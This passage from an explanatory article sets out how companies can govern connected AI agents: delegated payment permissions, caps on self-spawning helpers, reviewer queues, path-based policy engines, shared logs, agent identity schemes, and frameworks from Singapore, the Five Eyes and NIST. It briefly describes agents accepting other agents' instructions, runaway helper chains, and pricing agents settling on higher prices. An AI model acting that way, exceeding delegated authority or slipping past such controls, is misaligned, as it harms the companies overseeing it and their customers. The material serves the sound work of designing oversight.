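
Suppose an employee of the furniture maker may approve payments of up to €50,000. The employee lets the accounts agent pay invoices of up to €20,000, but only to bank accounts listed in the ledger. The accounts agent then tries to authorise the payments agent to send €18,400 to the account on the forged invoice. That account is not in the ledger, so the accounts agent has no authority to pay it and cannot give that authority to the payments agent. A program that compares the accounts agent's own permission with the one it is trying to grant would reject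 the new permission. If the employee had limited only the amount, the program would have accepted it.

The protection therefore depends on how precisely people write the permissions. Narrow permissions take time to write and sometimes stop legitimate work. For example, a real supplier that had just changed banks would have to wait until an accountant updated the ledger. The company also has to check who originally made a request, because language-model agents tend to accept instructions from other agents, and not every agent in the company should be able to tell the payments agent to move money.

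Delegation also lets agents multiply. If an agent can start three helpers, and each of those can start three more, there can be 40 agents after three rounds and 1,093 after six. A cap of 25 agents per task would stop the growth in the third round. Reid and colleagues recommend such caps, along with limits on tool use and an expiry time for each agent. Stopping an agent should also stop all the helpers it started, which might otherwise keep running with nobody in charge.

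Such limits take few resources, and people can apply them without understanding what the agents are doing. A cap can therefore stop a large but legitimate job as easily as a runaway chain. Halting a chain can also leave work half finished, such as an order that an agent has placed but not paid for. Saving checkpoints helps only with steps that the company can undo.

### Reviewers and tests

Human approval becomes less reliable as agents produce more work. People with a long queue tend to approve requests out of habit and may eventually lose the skill to judge them. Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing the agents down when the queue exceeds it. They also propose planting known errors in the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

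Another remedy is to send people only the decisions that matter most. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the software company Dayos did this for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake could do, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. Agents take no part in the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

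Out of 1,000 requests, engineers would therefore approve 300 and handle 100 themselves. The approach seems sensible, but the case study relies on the company's own account and reports savings in licence fees, not error rates. The approach also scores each type of request separately, so it would not detect several low-risk actions that together cause serious harm.

To find failures caused by agents interacting, a company has to test its agents together before launch. The researchers recommend starting in a closed environment with few agents and few permitted actions, then adding more. Testers should also introduce faults, such as a corrupted message or a missing helper, and check whether the system stops them from spreading. The number of tests grows quickly, since five agents form 10 possible pairs and 20 agents form 190. Each test also needs repeating because the same starting point can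 lead to different results.

### A rule on the whole sequence

Permissions usually apply to one action at a time. Suppose a company's agent A is allowed to read customer files and its agent B is allowed to email outsiders, because their ordinary work requires it. The company doesn't want customer information to leave by email without approval, but it can't express that rule as a permission for A or for B. Taking away B's email access would prevent the leak but also block B's useful messages.

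Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that apply to a path, the sequence of steps an agent has taken so far. Each rule is a function

π(a, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1,

where a is the agent, P its path, s the action it proposes to take next and Σ a record shared across all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. An ordinary permission check is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action and always returns 0 or 1. Telling the agent not to email customer data doesn't count as a rule in this sense, because an instruction makes a violation less likely but can't block one. IMDA similarly advises companies that use OpenClaw to enforce human approval through the system where possible, since an agent may "forget" an instruction.

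A program called a policy engine evaluates the rules before each action goes ahead. For A and B, it could work as follows.

1. A asks to read a customer file. It has permission, so the engine lets it and notes in the shared record that this task has used data at sensitivity level 4 on a scale of 0 to 5.
2. A asks B to write to an outside consultant. The engine records that B's job is part of A's task.
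3. B proposes to send the email. B has read nothing sensitive itself, and its permission check returns 0.
4. The sequence rule applies to every outside message. It divides the highest sensitivity level recorded for the task by the top of the scale and returns 4/5 = 0.8.
5. The engine compares the score with thresholds that the company has chosen. If the company allows scores below 0.3, blocks those above 0.9 and requires human approval for the rest, the email waits for a person.

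If A had read only a public price list at level 0, the same email would have gone out at once. The rule does not depend on the message's text, so it would also hold back a harmless email sent after A had read a customer file. This caution adds to the reviewers' queue.

The same method could maintain an information barrier. A bank may have to keep its advisers, who know about pending deals, separate from its traders. If an advisory agent reads deal data and then gives a trading agent a task, each may have acted within its own permissions. The engine can stop the handover only because the shared record shows which side's data the advisory agent has already used. Sequence rules alone would not have revealed the approval gap in the lending example, because each application followed a permitted path. The shared record would also have needed to keep approval totals for each group.

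### What sequence rules cost

An engine usually applies many rules to each action. Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores into the probability that the action breaks at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

If 30 rules each return 0.02, v is 1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45. With the thresholds above, the engine would hold an action for approval even though no single rule gave much reason for concern. The formula also treats the rules as independent, so two rules that respond to the same danger count it twice. The paper recommends running new rules in log-only mode before letting them block anything.

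A harder problem is that nobody knows whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a violation. To find out, researchers would need many records of agents' work in which people had marked the real violations, and too few exist so far. This undermines the paper's most ambitious idea, a risk budget for all of an organisation's agents. The organisation would get as much useful work from them as it could while keeping the expected number of violations below a limit, such as 0.1. Without calibrated scores, it can't tell whether it is within the limit. Simple yes-or-no rules, which Kaptein and colleagues expect most rules to be, avoid the problem. One could block any outside email after an agent has read a customer file, unless a person has approved it.

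The engine is also a single point of failure. If it stops working, the company must either halt all its agents or let them run unchecked. The paper argues that halting is the only acceptable default where regulation requires the controls. The shared record may also lag slightly behind events when many agents act at once, so B's email could go out before the engine registers what A read.

Whoever controls the engine's log holds a lot of sensitive information, including the customer data the rule is meant to protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping two sets of records. Auditors could routinely read which agent acted, when and under which rule, but could open the contents of files and messages only to investigate an incident.

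There is no field evidence yet that the method works. The paper contains no experiments, and two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing such an engine. They expect the checks to take little time compared with running the language model, because most rules need only a few stored values, but they have not published measurements. The engine can block an action only if the agent has to send it through the engine first. With an outside supplier's agent, a company may get only logs, which would let it discover a violation but not prevent it.

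### Several organisations under shared rules

If A and B belong to different companies, neither company's engine covers the whole sequence. Kaptein and colleagues leave this case to future research. A's company could label the handover to show that the task has used customer data at level 4, and B's company would agree by contract to treat the labelled task as though its own agent had read the file. The label would reveal little about the customers, but both companies would need the same sensitivity scale. They would also need to agree on what ordinary business terms mean, and Reid and colleagues think the shared agreement should define phrases such as "place order" and "authorise payment".

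Investigators could use a shared log to check whether the companies had kept to their agreement. Each company would record its own agents' actions and sign the record with a cryptographic key, so that others could verify who made it and detect later changes. A shared identity system would link every agent in the records to a company. After a loss, the companies would combine their records into one sequence. In the forged invoice case, this sequence would show at which handover the account number changed. However, a company could sign a false record, and the signature would not reveal this.

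Companies may be reluctant to share even a basic log, because a list of transactions can reveal a supplier's customers and sales. But in a 2025 trial by Swift, the international bank-messaging network, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. This suggests that companies could sometimes share less when a log is meant to spot fraud, though an investigator tracing one payment would still need the individual records.

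A platform can avoid long negotiations by writing the rules itself, as an online marketplace does for its sellers. The platform would then have a log of all their dealings and could suspend any of them. Reid and colleagues do not study market power, and they treat a platform that runs its own agents like any other participant. But a marketplace that also sells goods could use the log to study its competitors. An independent organisation should probably hold the log, or at least audit who reads it.

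Mistakes in authorisation are harder to undo when a deal involves more than one company. In one of the report's examples, a buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller has done nothing wrong, so the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. The agent should have checked its limit again just before committing. The marketplace could also make both agents confirm the terms in a fixed format and allow a cooling-off period before the deal becomes final, though this would lose some of the speed that makes agents attractive.

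Other problems appear only when someone compares the behaviour of many companies' agents. The report cites a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software, which was not based on language models. In markets with two or three sellers, margins rose by about 36%, although the programs had no explicit way to communicate. The companies profited at their customers' expense, so they had little reason to investigate. Reid and colleagues would therefore require participants to supply monitoring data and let the platform suspend agents whose prices rose together. The platform would need to interpret the data carefully, because petrol prices would also rise together if oil became more expensive.

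The platform could also apply automatic limits in stages, first slowing agents and then pausing them. For limits on shared resources, the researchers recommend keeping the trigger points secret so that agents don't adapt to them. US stock exchanges, by contrast, publish the price falls that halt trading, which lets firms prepare. Secret triggers would be harder to prepare for and to challenge, so an outside auditor should be able to inspect them.

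A company can test its agents against imitations of its partners' agents, but the results will reflect its own guesses about how those agents behave. A shared test environment would be more realistic, and the agreement between the companies could require all of them to take part. Some companies would probably object to showing competitors how their agents negotiate.

The participants would also benefit from sharing failure reports. According to Reid and colleagues, public databases mostly contain incidents that became news, and nobody collects the less dramatic failures that companies discover internally. This makes it hard to judge which of the proposed safeguards are worth adopting.

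### Open environments

Reid and colleagues advise companies to assume that any unknown agent on the open web could be hostile. A company can restrict its own agent so tightly that a bad encounter does little harm, as with a shop's agent that only answers questions about the catalogue. A company that wants its agent to do more can join voluntary schemes that help parties who don't know each other establish trust.

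These schemes depend on being able to identify agents. The technical standards for this are mature, but there is no issuer of agent identities that most people trust. Let's Encrypt addressed a similar problem for websites by issuing free, automatic certificates that let browsers verify a site's address, and these became almost universal. Commercial platforms can identify their own agents, but people who run agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer, so any scheme would cover only some agents.

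Payment networks have made more progress. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. This creates a record at the point of payment, but it does not identify the other agents that helped choose the product.

An identity is also more useful if it leads to a person or company. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per person. A reputation system that counted each agent's recommendation separately would give some people far too much influence. Linking every agent to a verified person would correct this, but people would have to prove who they were, perhaps with an official document. The issuer might then be able to connect everything a person's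 agents did.

The issuer could also refuse or withdraw an identity, which would stop a company's agents from doing business with anyone who relied on the scheme. Project NANDA at MIT is building a registry with many operators instead of one owner, which would spread this power. But decentralised systems make it harder to cancel an identity, because no central provider is in contact with everyone who might check it. Current designs use credentials that expire quickly, but these suit short tasks better than agents that run for months.

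Agents on the open web also rely on tools that may have had little human review. The UK AI Security Institute found signs of AI authorship in 6% of MCP servers in early 2025 and 62% a year later. Publishers could sign each version of a tool so that agents could check the tool's origin before using it. A signature would not show that the tool was safe, and human reviewers would struggle to keep up with how quickly agents can write new ones.

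If a failure spread through several registries and platforms, their operators would have to coordinate to stop it. Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought the operators together to plan for this, and that it was unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted other companies' business. Each company can still limit what its own agents spend and how often they act.

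Tests of agents in open environments go out of date quickly. A booking agent that performed well against a handful of others may be competing with dozens for the same places six months later. Much of the research on this tier comes from simulations and small experiments. The report presents its discussion of environments shaped by agents as exploratory, not as a forecast.

### Official frameworks and their legal force

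Singapore launched its governance framework for AI agents on January 22, 2026. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. A company therefore can't be penalised just for ignoring the framework, but it can't avoid liability under other laws by blaming its agent.

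IMDA published version 1.5 on May 20, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June. The new version also covers risks from groups of agents, including pricing agents that settle on higher prices and a growing collection of agents that nobody manages centrally. IMDA warns that outcomes are harder to test and predict when agents cross organisational boundaries, especially if a company can't examine the other organisation's system. It advises companies to consider how much visibility and control they have over agents run by outside parties, and to agree responsibilities with their vendors. This is sound advice for the furniture maker, but it doesn't require the payments supplier to provide its logs.

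The revision took just under four months, far less time than the EU needed to amend its AI Act. IMDA could move quickly partly because the framework imposes no duties that companies would need to dispute or prepare for. In January, the ministry also announced that IMDA was developing guidelines for testing agents.

In 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) released non-binding guidance titled *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Reid and colleagues list it, along with Singapore's framework, among resources for governing single agents, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for connecting agents.

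The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative promotes research on agent identity and industry-led standards for secure agents that can work with other companies' systems. NIST does not regulate companies, so its standards become binding only if a law or contract requires them. Common standards would help most with chains that cross organisations, because no company can create them alone. But in August 2026, Reid and colleagues still found no clear institution to make different vendors' identity systems work together. They thought a government-funded standards body might be best placed to organise a trusted issuer of agent identities, but that none had taken on the job.
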